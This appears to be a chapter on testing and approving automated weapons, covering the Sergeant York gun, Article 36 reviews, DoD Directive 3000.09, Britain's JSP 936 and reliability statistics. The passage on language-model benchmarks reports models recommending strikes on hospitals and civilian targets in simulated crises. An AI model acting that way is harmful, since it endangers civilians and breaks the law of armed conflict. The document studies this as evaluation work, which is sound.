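| Guns already paid for | Cost of finishing | Value of the full set | Gain from finishing rather than cancelling |
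|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $120 million | −$80 million |
| 10 | $150 million | $120 million | −$30 million |
| 16 | $120 million | $120 million | 0 |
| 25 | $75 million | $120 million | $45 million |

Before production starts, the ministry should refuse the guns. Once it has paid for more than 16, it should buy the rest, even though the programme as a whole still loses $80 million. A fee for breaking the contract would lower that threshold. A test result that would have stopped the programme in its first year may therefore not stop it in its third, and a supplier who knows this has reason to start production early.

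The calculation holds only if the flawed gun would do more good than harm in service. If it would not, cancelling is right no matter how many guns are already in storage.

### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army's Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled in 1985, was meant to meet a real need. Soviet attack helicopters could fire anti-tank missiles from beyond the range of the Army's Vulcan gun, and the Vulcan's carrier struggled to keep up with the newest tanks. The Army wanted a gun with its own radar and a computer that would pick out aircraft, rank them and aim, leaving the crew to fire.

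To save time, the Army asked for a design built largely from existing parts. Ford Aerospace used the hull of an old M48 tank, two 40-millimetre guns and a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's. Ford won the competition against General Dynamics in 1981. The Pentagon approved production the next year, although prototypes had shown faults and the decisive trials were still three years away. The Army planned to buy 618 vehicles.

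In 1985 crews used the gun in simulated battles and fired it at target drones. John Krings, the first director of the operational test office Congress had created in 1983, reported that the gun was more capable than its predecessor, the Vulcan, but did not adequately protect the troops it accompanied. He also found it unsuitable for service because it was out of order too often.

Weinberger stopped the programme that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. Completing it would have cost roughly $3 billion more, and he said the improvement the gun offered was not worth the extra money. By then, newer Soviet missiles could also outrange the York, so even a reliable gun would have met only the previous decade's need.

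His reasoning was sound because he compared the money still to be spent with what it would buy. The 1982 decision to start production before realistic trials was weaker. Waiting for the trials would have delayed the Army somewhat but saved much of the $1.8 billion. The Army's defence is that the helicopter threat was real and that early production would have gained years if the gun had worked.

People repeat two stories about the York more often than any test result. In one, it swung its barrels towards a stand of visiting officers at a demonstration in 1982. In the other, its radar locked on to a latrine's ventilation fan. Both stories spread through press reports and their details vary, so they are doubtful evidence, and Krings's findings explain the cancellation without them.

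### Legal review under Article 36

A weapon that passes its tests also needs a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins with study and development, so a state that waits until it has signed the purchase contract has started late. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

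The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The last question is partly technical for the gun at the base. A lawyer cannot answer it without knowing how often the software mistakes other objects for drones, and in what weather, and a lawyer who relied on the manufacturer's demonstration would know only what it showed.

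The article refers to "some or all circumstances", so the reviewers can give a conditional answer. They might find automatic mode lawful only while the gun cannot turn towards the helicopter's route. Such conditions have to be given to the crew as orders or built into the gun as physical stops, because they have no effect if they are only recorded in the lawyer's file.

Even a careful review leaves most of the fielding decision open. Reviewers cannot determine whether a particular attack will be lawful, because that depends on who and what is nearby at the time. The review also does not address whether the base needs the gun, whether the money could be better spent, or the Pope's objection to machines making lethal decisions.

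Outsiders can seldom check a state's weapons review, because Article 36 does not oblige the state to publish it or let anyone else judge it. A state may also decide that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon and needs no review. When an update changes how a gun classifies objects, the review's conclusion may no longer apply to it.

Speed is now an official aim. Under the American counter-drone memorandum of September 2026, legal reviews should generally finish within 10 days of reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that five other units already use, but for a new classifier, the time limit matters less than whether the "necessary information" includes operational test results.

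### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 sends to senior officials

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons within its scope to pass realistic tests and let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Only some of these weapons must also go through a separate review by the department's most senior officials.

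| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| An operator selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon has no autonomous mode | No |
| A supervised autonomous weapon defends a staffed base, or a vehicle with people aboard, by firing at objects in a sudden or massed attack | No |
| A supervised autonomous weapon defends deployed uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects | No |
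| An autonomous weapon uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Before development and again before fielding |
| An approved weapon changes so much in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that the old approval no longer covers it | Both reviews again |

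Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can stop it. Before development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

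The first three signatories review the plans to check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot keep to the intended time and area, that the department has planned realistic tests, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. The second group reviews the results, and requires demonstrated training and controls, a completed legal review, and test evidence in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do. It must also see a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings or use, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon when it behaves in unintended ways.

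The gun at the base would probably be exempt from this review, so no under secretary would have to ask about the helicopter. The gun defends an installation with people in it, its intended targets are objects, and its automatic mode is for massed attacks. It therefore fits the second row of the table, provided an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its owners would have to document that conclusion before development and again before fielding, and the ordinary rules on testing and legal review would still apply.

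The exemption makes sense for a crew with no time to approve each shot. But it is based on the gun's intended target, and the danger at the base is that the gun will fire at something else by mistake. A commander there should ask for the evidence that the senior reviewers would have demanded, even though the directive does not require them to review the gun.

The directive also lets any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It does not define urgency, set an end date or list evidence that the request must include. Read literally, the text allows a waiver of both the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive sets out the duties to test the weapon and review its legality separately, so a waiver should leave them in force.

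The public knows little about how this process works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about which weapons have gone through it. Congress has asked for more information. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", amends an earlier law on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

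### Whether the directive has been revised

The first version of the directive was issued in 2012 and the second in January 2023. An official described the 2023 text as "a clarification, not a major change", in an account published by DoD ManTech. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered a third version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

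Whether the department met the deadline is unclear, because no public report of a new version had been found by early December 2026. Readers can check the department's official list of directives for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

The White House justified the order by saying that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors moved ahead with little regard for human oversight. Yearly review has some merit, because a rule written for one generation of software may not suit the next, but it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rule.

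A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision that weakened safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). After such an incident, the United States might lose its bases in the country or its right to fly over it. An enemy who understood this would have a motive to provoke an incident by deceiving a weapon that had been fielded too early. The directive's required tests against "adaptive adversaries" are meant to expose this danger, which a test against birds and hobby drones would miss.

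### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules cover AI across the ministry's work, from office software to weapons. The main defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams assess the ethical risks of what they are building. Approval moves to more senior people as the assessed risk rises.

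The two documents therefore cover different systems. The American review depends on whether a weapon selects and engages targets by itself, whatever technique it uses, while the British rules depend on whether a system uses AI and how risky that use is. A program that ranks people as possible targets and leaves the decision to an officer falls under JSP 936, but it could fall outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes systems that are not weapons. An older missile that picks its own targets by simple fixed rules could fall under the American directive but not the British AI rules.

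For the base's gun, the British approach has an advantage, because the assessment would count the risk to the helicopter even though the gun is defensive. But it relies more on the judgment of the project's own organisation. A British team that rates its system as low-risk keeps the decision at a junior level, whereas an American team with an autonomous weapon that attacks people cannot avoid senior review by giving it a low rating. Both documents are departmental policy, which a later minister or secretary can rewrite. Britain's duty under Article 36 would still apply after such a change because it is a treaty obligation.

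### Fewer testers and wider powers to waive

Under Directive 3000.09, the operational test office that reported on the Sergeant York sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards, and decides what data units must collect after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its former size. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

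The pressure continued the following year, when the Pentagon's next budget request cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The armed services can still run their own tests, but they are also the customers. The office is separate so that its staff lose nothing if a favoured weapon fails.

The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, has since questioned officials on 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects about how they follow the department's rules, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously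 monitor the system in service. The group that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects cannot represent 300, and some of them were at an early stage, when gaps are normal. The answer about monitoring is still worrying, because a stop condition cannot work without monitoring. For example, a rule that switches off the gun's automatic mode after too many shots at harmless objects works only if someone counts those shots.

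The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats many internal requirements as obstacles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy orders the removal of "blockers" and does not mention the department's ethical principles for AI. The strategy also directs officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles, so the two documents are in tension. Defense One expects commanders to interpret the requirement for human control differently as a result.

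The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, on the grounds that slowness is now the greater risk. Some internal rules surely should be removed, such as one requiring a second safety examination of an identical system in an identical role. But the strategy counts testing and certification among the possible obstacles, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that no statute requires. The directive reserves its waiver for the deputy secretary, and it is unclear whether the board could act in his place. An official who receives a waiver from the board should ask which requirement it removes, who wanted that requirement, and what now serves its purpose.

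The counter-drone memorandum shifts the burden in a similar way, but only for one kind of equipment. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and that anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to a joint task force. If an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester informs Hegseth's office. Written reasons for refusal are good practice, but if approvals don't need an equally full explanation, officials will find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

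The memorandum also directs approvers to reuse existing test results when commanders face the same threat. This saves time when the surroundings are also similar, but the base would learn little about its hospital traffic from tests on a desert range, even if the hostile drones were the same model.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a four-star command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, and Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Military Times quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He cited Ukraine, where forces have had to adapt their equipment quickly as conditions change. Under his approach, "warfighting acquisition", soldiers, engineers and companies work together in short development cycles, and money and decisions move closer to front-line units.

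Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, promised in October that "evidence will decide outcomes". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they will use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They added that nobody would declare a system ready on paper. This is a better standard than a supplier's demonstration. It makes cancellation an expected outcome and lets commanders in Europe and the Pacific choose different equipment for different needs.

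But combat is a poor substitute for an operational test. Under Directive 3000.09, even a prototype is fielded once it is available for operational use, so any senior approval a weapon needs must come before it is sent into combat to test its performance. Combat also reveals some faults more readily than others. A unit soon notices when a drone misses, but may never learn what a drone hit by mistake several kilometres away.

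The timetable adds further pressure. According to the National Law Review, the Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year. A date set before the tests can help planners, but it becomes dangerous if a programme that fails its trial in 2027 keeps the date and skips the repeat trial.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that West and Strasiser intend to give the president a commander's name by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. The president can create such a command under existing law if he notifies Congress, as the National Law Review explains, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation. The budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation.

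Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would supply part of that legislation. It would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to conduct operational tests, though with narrower purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. One command could then train the users, promote the technology and test whether it works. Problems found in testing might be fixed sooner as a result. But the arrangement would also make an independent test office more necessary, while the Pentagon has been shrinking that office.

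The committee's bill also contains restraints. Liang reports that it would write the 3000.09 review into law, require a record of failures and near misses, and make the operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

Section 917 appeared only in the Senate committee's bill and was still undecided in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the new command in the defence bill as weak. The two chambers still had to agree on a text after elections that gave the Democrats control of both from January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's prospects uncertain. West and Strasiser's memorandum says that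 the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act, so the command may go ahead in some form without section 917. The 3000.09 review has no such fallback and will remain a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself unless Congress writes it into law.

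## How much test evidence a fielding decision needs

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests but sets no number of trials, so whoever approves a weapon has to decide how many are enough. They can turn "reliable enough" into a number by specifying which failure to avoid, the highest rate of that failure they would tolerate, and how confident they need to be that the true rate is no higher.

The first step is to define the failure, because one system can fail in ways that need different measures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish between the probability of failure on demand, which suits an emergency system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, and the rate of failures over time, which suits a system that constantly controls something dangerous. The gun at the imaginary air base needs both measures.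 Each hostile drone is a demand on the gun, and letting one through is a failure on demand. Harmless objects also pass all day, so the commander needs a limit on wrong shots per object or per month.

### The number of failure-free trials

Let *R* be the reliability the commander requires, meaning the probability that the system gets one trial right. If the trials are independent, a system with exactly that reliability gets *n* in a row right with probability *R*^*n*, and a worse system has a smaller chance. For a confidence of *C*, the chance that an inadequate system passes by luck must be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting *R*^*n* equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

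*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the tolerable failure rate gives a quick approximation at 95% confidence. The last column below shows how long the trials would take at the base's rate of 20 harmless objects a day.

| Required reliability | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Traffic needed for 95% |
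|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 3 days |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 15 days |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 4 years |

Higher confidence adds about a third to the testing required, while each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies it by ten. An official can therefore shorten a test far more by accepting a higher failure rate than by accepting less confidence.

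The manufacturer's demonstration looks weak by this standard. The gun fired at none of 50 harmless objects, but a gun that fires at 5.8% of harmless objects would get the same result in one such test out of twenty. At the base, that rate would mean more than one shot a day at a harmless object. The 19 hits on 20 target drones are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 78%.

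A confidence of 95% means that an inadequate system would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95% likely to be adequate, because that also depends on what the commander believed beforehand. If an adequate system always passes, a commander who was 90% sure of the system before the test should be just over 99% sure after a pass, and one who was 50% sure should be about 95% sure.

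A sound system can still fail the test. A gun with a true reliability of 99.9% fails a tenth as often as a 99% requirement allows, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. If the testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the same confidence, but they then reject that gun only 8% of the time. They have to choose the rule before they start, because a supplier who may restart the count after every failure will eventually pass without improving anything.

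The trials also have to test for the failure that matters. If 290 of the 299 objects are birds, the test provides almost no evidence about how the system responds to the hospital's helicopter. The commander should set a separate requirement for crewed aircraft and, with the gun unloaded, have the helicopter fly past from different directions and in different light and weather. Repeating the same pass 299 times would not give 299 independent trials.

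### Failures too rare to test for

To show at 95% confidence that something happens no more than once in a given period, testers need about three such periods without it. If the commander will tolerate one wrong shot a year in continuous automatic operation, the base needs about three years of traffic without a wrong shot. For failures that kill people, the tolerable rate is usually much lower, so the test must be much longer.

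*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths occur and the aim is to estimate their rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles could give useful evidence about them.

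*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the trial formula above.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

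Finding and fixing faults during a test improves reliability more and more slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, testers of a command-and-control program recorded 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the last, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often are found first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

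They also calculate that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a one in two chance of getting through the next 1,000. A supplier's good record adds little. If a firm's last five products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the sixth will too is six in seven.

Engineers sometimes try to escape these limits by having several separately written programs vote. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs, the chance of a joint failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if their failures are independent, but could be as high as one in 100 if they aren't. Experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. At the base, two classifiers trained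 on the same recordings might both mistake a helicopter flying straight at the camera for a drone.

So for the rarest and worst failures, the decision has to rest partly on evidence other than trials. A steel stop that keeps the barrels from turning towards the flight path doesn't need 30,000 trials, because engineers know how steel fails and can make the stop several times stronger than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such safety margin, because a tiny change in its input can change its output completely. The stop helps because it is simple, and they warn that moving a complicated function from software into hardware solves nothing, since the design mistakes move with it.

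Not every system needs such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology used to protect against an enemy also introduces more faults. They also point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk in operations where human surgeons often fail. A few hundred or a few thousand trials can be enough when the existing alternative performs badly and the system only has to perform better.

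### Why most alarms can be false

Even when a system passes its trials, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose it tracks 10,000 objects, 10 of them hostile, and it detects 99% of the hostile objects but misidentifies 1% of the rest as hostile. It would raise about 100 false alarms and 10 correct ones.

| | Objects | Reported as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 99.9 |
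| All | 10,000 | 109.8 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms, about 9%, are real. The system performs as specified, but harmless objects outnumber hostile ones 999 to 1, so even the small share that triggers alarms produces far more false alarms than real ones. With 16 hostile objects, closer to the imaginary base's rate of one a month, still only 14% of alarms would be real.

In approval mode, the operator would see about ten false alarms for every real one and might learn to dismiss every alarm. In automatic mode, the gun would fire at about 100 harmless objects for every 10,000 tracked, which takes 500 days. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, although a system that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

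Reducing the misreporting rate helps much more than improving detection. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the share of alarms that are real from half to about 91%. But by the trial formula, testers would need nearly 30,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate the 0.01% rate.

The proportions also change during a raid. If 10 of the 20 objects in the sky are hostile, the same system produces 9.9 real alarms and 0.1 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are real. This is a good reason to allow automatic mode only during raids, provided that something other than the classifier establishes that a raid is under way. Otherwise, the classifier could misidentify a flock of birds as hostile, and those false alarms could switch automatic mode on.

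The calculation assumes that every harmless object is equally likely to be misreported, which is rarely true. An average error rate of 1% might hide frequent errors on one type of aircraft if there are almost none on birds. The Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003 also worked where friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

### When trial results stop applying

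The trial formula is valid only if the objects in the trial resemble those the system will encounter in service. A reliability figure therefore applies to a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to use results from one environment to calculate how reliable software will be in another, because nobody knows how to measure the difference between the two environments.

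Systems that learn from data can fail where their developers have reason to expect success. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time engineers adjust it to do better in those tests, they may make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. Nobody would notice until someone used it there. Testers can guard against this by reserving one site or season that the engineers never see and using it only for the final trial.

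An enemy looks for the hard cases and repeats them, whereas weather produces them at some natural rate. Suppose the gun misses only drones that approach low from behind the hangars, and these make up 1% of the drones in the trial. An enemy who discovers this may send every drone in the next raid by that route, and the hit rate would fall from 99% to zero. More trials of the same sort would not reveal the danger. The base needs a team whose job is to defeat the gun, with enough time to learn from its attempts. Such a team produces a list of weaknesses rather than a failure rate, and the commander has to judge how soon the enemy could find each one.

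Software updates make earlier test results out of date. Directive 3000.09 requires new reviews after substantial changes, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that it does not define which model updates are substantial or how often a retrained model needs another evaluation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even a fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They conclude that the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

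This conflicts with fast development. At the base, the 2,995 trials for 99.9% reliability take 150 days of traffic. If the supplier updates the classifier every month, no version will complete them. The testers can replay recordings of past traffic through each new version in an afternoon, which will catch many new errors on old cases. But if the engineers have access to the recordings, they may tune the software to them, and an error-free replay is then weak evidence about next month's traffic. The owner can also accept fewer updates, perhaps two a year plus urgent repairs, and give each one a proper trial.

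### Tests of language models in military decisions

Testing is harder still when the system gives advice and experts disagree about the right answer. Armed forces are trying out large language models (programs that generate text) for drafting plans and recommending actions. Two recent studies tested whether commercial and freely available models would comply with the law of armed conflict.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. The models had to recommend a course of action in each scenario. Military lawyers turned legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the model's recommendation respected.

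| Group | Compliance with the law of armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Commercial models | Claude Opus 4.6: 92.0%; GPT-5.4 Pro: 88.5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 85.0% |
| Large open models | DeepSeek-V3.2: 82.2%; Qwen3.5-397B: 79.0%; Llama-4-Maverick: 75.6% |
| Small models that run on a laptop | Qwen3.5-4B: 38.5%; Phi-3 Mini: 35.0%; Llama-3.2-3B: 31.0% |

The most common violations were disproportionate force and attacks on protected sites. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected. Compressing a model to run on weaker hardware reduced compliance. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% when its internal numbers were stored in 4 bits rather than 16. If a supplier tests the full model but delivers a compressed one, the tests therefore don't show how well the delivered model complies. Letting models reason in writing before they answered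 raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also removed or falsified part of the information. On a separate 0-to-1 scale for the quality of tactical decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When 40% of the reports contradicted others, it scored 0.48. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the rest instead of asking for clarification or choosing a cautious course.

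These numbers are less exact than they look. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, each judge disagreed with human experts in 7% to 15% of cases, about as often as the best model broke the law. A majority vote removes errors only if the judges err on different cases. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, so the date or the version must be wrong unless the team had early access. Even a perfect record on 136 independent scenarios would show only that a model is at least about 97.8% reliable, at 95% confidence.

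The gap between the small models and the others is too wide for these problems to explain. The ranking among the top three is much less certain.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how models behaved over the course of simulated crises. Six fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, ten in each of three regions. At least one nation attacked a purely civilian target in 16.7% of the runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA-3.1. The average number of such attacks per run was 0.90, 1.50 and 3.47 respectively, though only the difference between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 was statistically significant. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, estimated from past conflicts, rose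 from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test asking each model a single question would have missed.

The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. LLaMA-3.1 failed in two-thirds of runs. Each run allowed up to 252 decisions, with six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns. If the nations used every action available, the model attacked a civilian target in about 1.4% of decisions. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so a supplier could quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

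Neither study can show how often a model would recommend an unlawful attack in a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half the 30 options were military strikes, and that a model adapted for military use might behave differently. No human officers played the same crises, so the results do not show whether the models did better or worse than officers would have. The simulations also leave out the officer who would receive the recommendation and might reject it, or accept it because time is short.

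Simulations are better at ruling systems out than at clearing them for use. If a model recommends bombing a hospital when it has complete information and no time pressure, its owner has reason to keep it away from target selection until someone has fixed the fault and tested it again. A model that passes has only qualified for a more realistic trial with officers. The findings also apply only to the models tested. Drinkall's three were old when WARBENCH appeared, and developers have since released newer ones. No comparable test of those later models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so a buyer considering one would have to commission a new test.

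### Limited fielding and stop conditions

Once testers have learned what they can from trials, limited fielding can provide evidence about crews, maintenance and the enemy's reactions while keeping the possible harm small. The commander can restrict the gun by place, task, time or number of units. For example, automatic mode might cover only the sector over empty ground, fire only at small, slow objects, and work only after a person has declared a raid.

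Restrictions also reduce the evidence needed beforehand. Suppose the commander accepts one expected wrong shot in ten years. In continuous operation, the gun would encounter 73,000 harmless objects in that time, and the testers would need about 219,000 failure-free trials, or 30 years of traffic. If automatic mode is on for only an hour a month, the gun would encounter about 100 harmless objects in ten years while in that mode. A misreporting rate of 1% would then be acceptable, and 299 failure-free trials would be enough. This calculation assumes that the sky looks the same during a raid as on an ordinary day. Smoke, debris and returning aircraft could make that assumption false, so some of the trials should include them.

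But an hour a month produces very little new evidence about false alarms. The base can collect much more in approval mode, because every alarm the operator correctly rejects is a wrong shot that automatic mode would have fired. With a few months of these records, the commander could answer much of the question without any added danger.

The commander should write down the stop conditions before the first day of use. After an incident, the people who championed the system will be tempted to call it a special case. For the gun, the list might look like this:

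| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The software marks a crewed aircraft as hostile | Automatic mode goes off everywhere until investigators find the cause |
| The software misreports two of any 300 successive harmless objects | Automatic mode goes off, and the crew collects records in approval mode |
| The supplier changes the classifier | Automatic mode stays off until the new version passes its own trial |
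| The recording of alarms and shots fails | Automatic mode stays off until the recording works |
| Ninety days pass | Permission ends unless the commander renews it in writing |

The second condition balances the risk of switching off a good system against the risk of leaving a bad one on. Over a single block of 300 objects, a good system that misreports one in 1,000 would trigger the condition less than 4% of the time, while a bad one that misreports one in 50 would trigger it more than 98% of the time. If a single error were enough, the good system would be switched off in about a quarter of such blocks, and the crew would soon push to drop the rule. For crewed aircraft, a single error is the right limit because the next one could kill people.

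Someone other than the programme's manager should count the errors and have the authority to switch automatic mode off. The commander also needs a fair comparison before widening the limits. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing a system used in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. The commander should therefore compare the system's record over empty ground with the crew's record over the same ground. Even a good record there is little evidence of how the system would perform on the side facing the hospital.

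### The objection that combat becomes the test

Limited fielding in war means learning from mistakes that may kill people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments unsure of what their AI weapons can do may also seek out conflict to test them. The enemy learns from limited fielding too, and may have a countermeasure ready by the time full fielding begins.

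Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, judged it still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation. If that is right, the first users of any complex critical system are taking part in a test. Refusing to field such systems until testing is complete would mean never fielding them, including those that would save lives.

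The objection still rules out using combat to learn what could have been learned on a test range. A useful check is whether the commander would use the system in the same way if nobody were collecting data. During a massed raid, a commander would switch on automatic mode over empty ground anyway, because the base needs the protection and the crew would otherwise be overwhelmed. Sending an untested weapon on a mission that an older one could do as well fails the check, because it gains only information and the people near the target bear the risk.

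Systems that recommend people as targets are the hardest to justify on this basis. The gun's crew can often examine what it hit, and a shot over empty ground will usually harm nobody. But a wrong name on a target list may lead to a death that everyone involved records as a success. Such failures would never trigger the stop condition, however many there were, unless someone independently investigated a sample of the strikes.

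## Automated weapons that were regretted, restricted or withdrawn

A stop condition for an automated weapon is useful only if the people in charge can notice a failure, understand it and stop the weapon in time. A crew may not use a stop button because they see no reason to, and a commander who has good reason to worry about a missile may be unable to call it back.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

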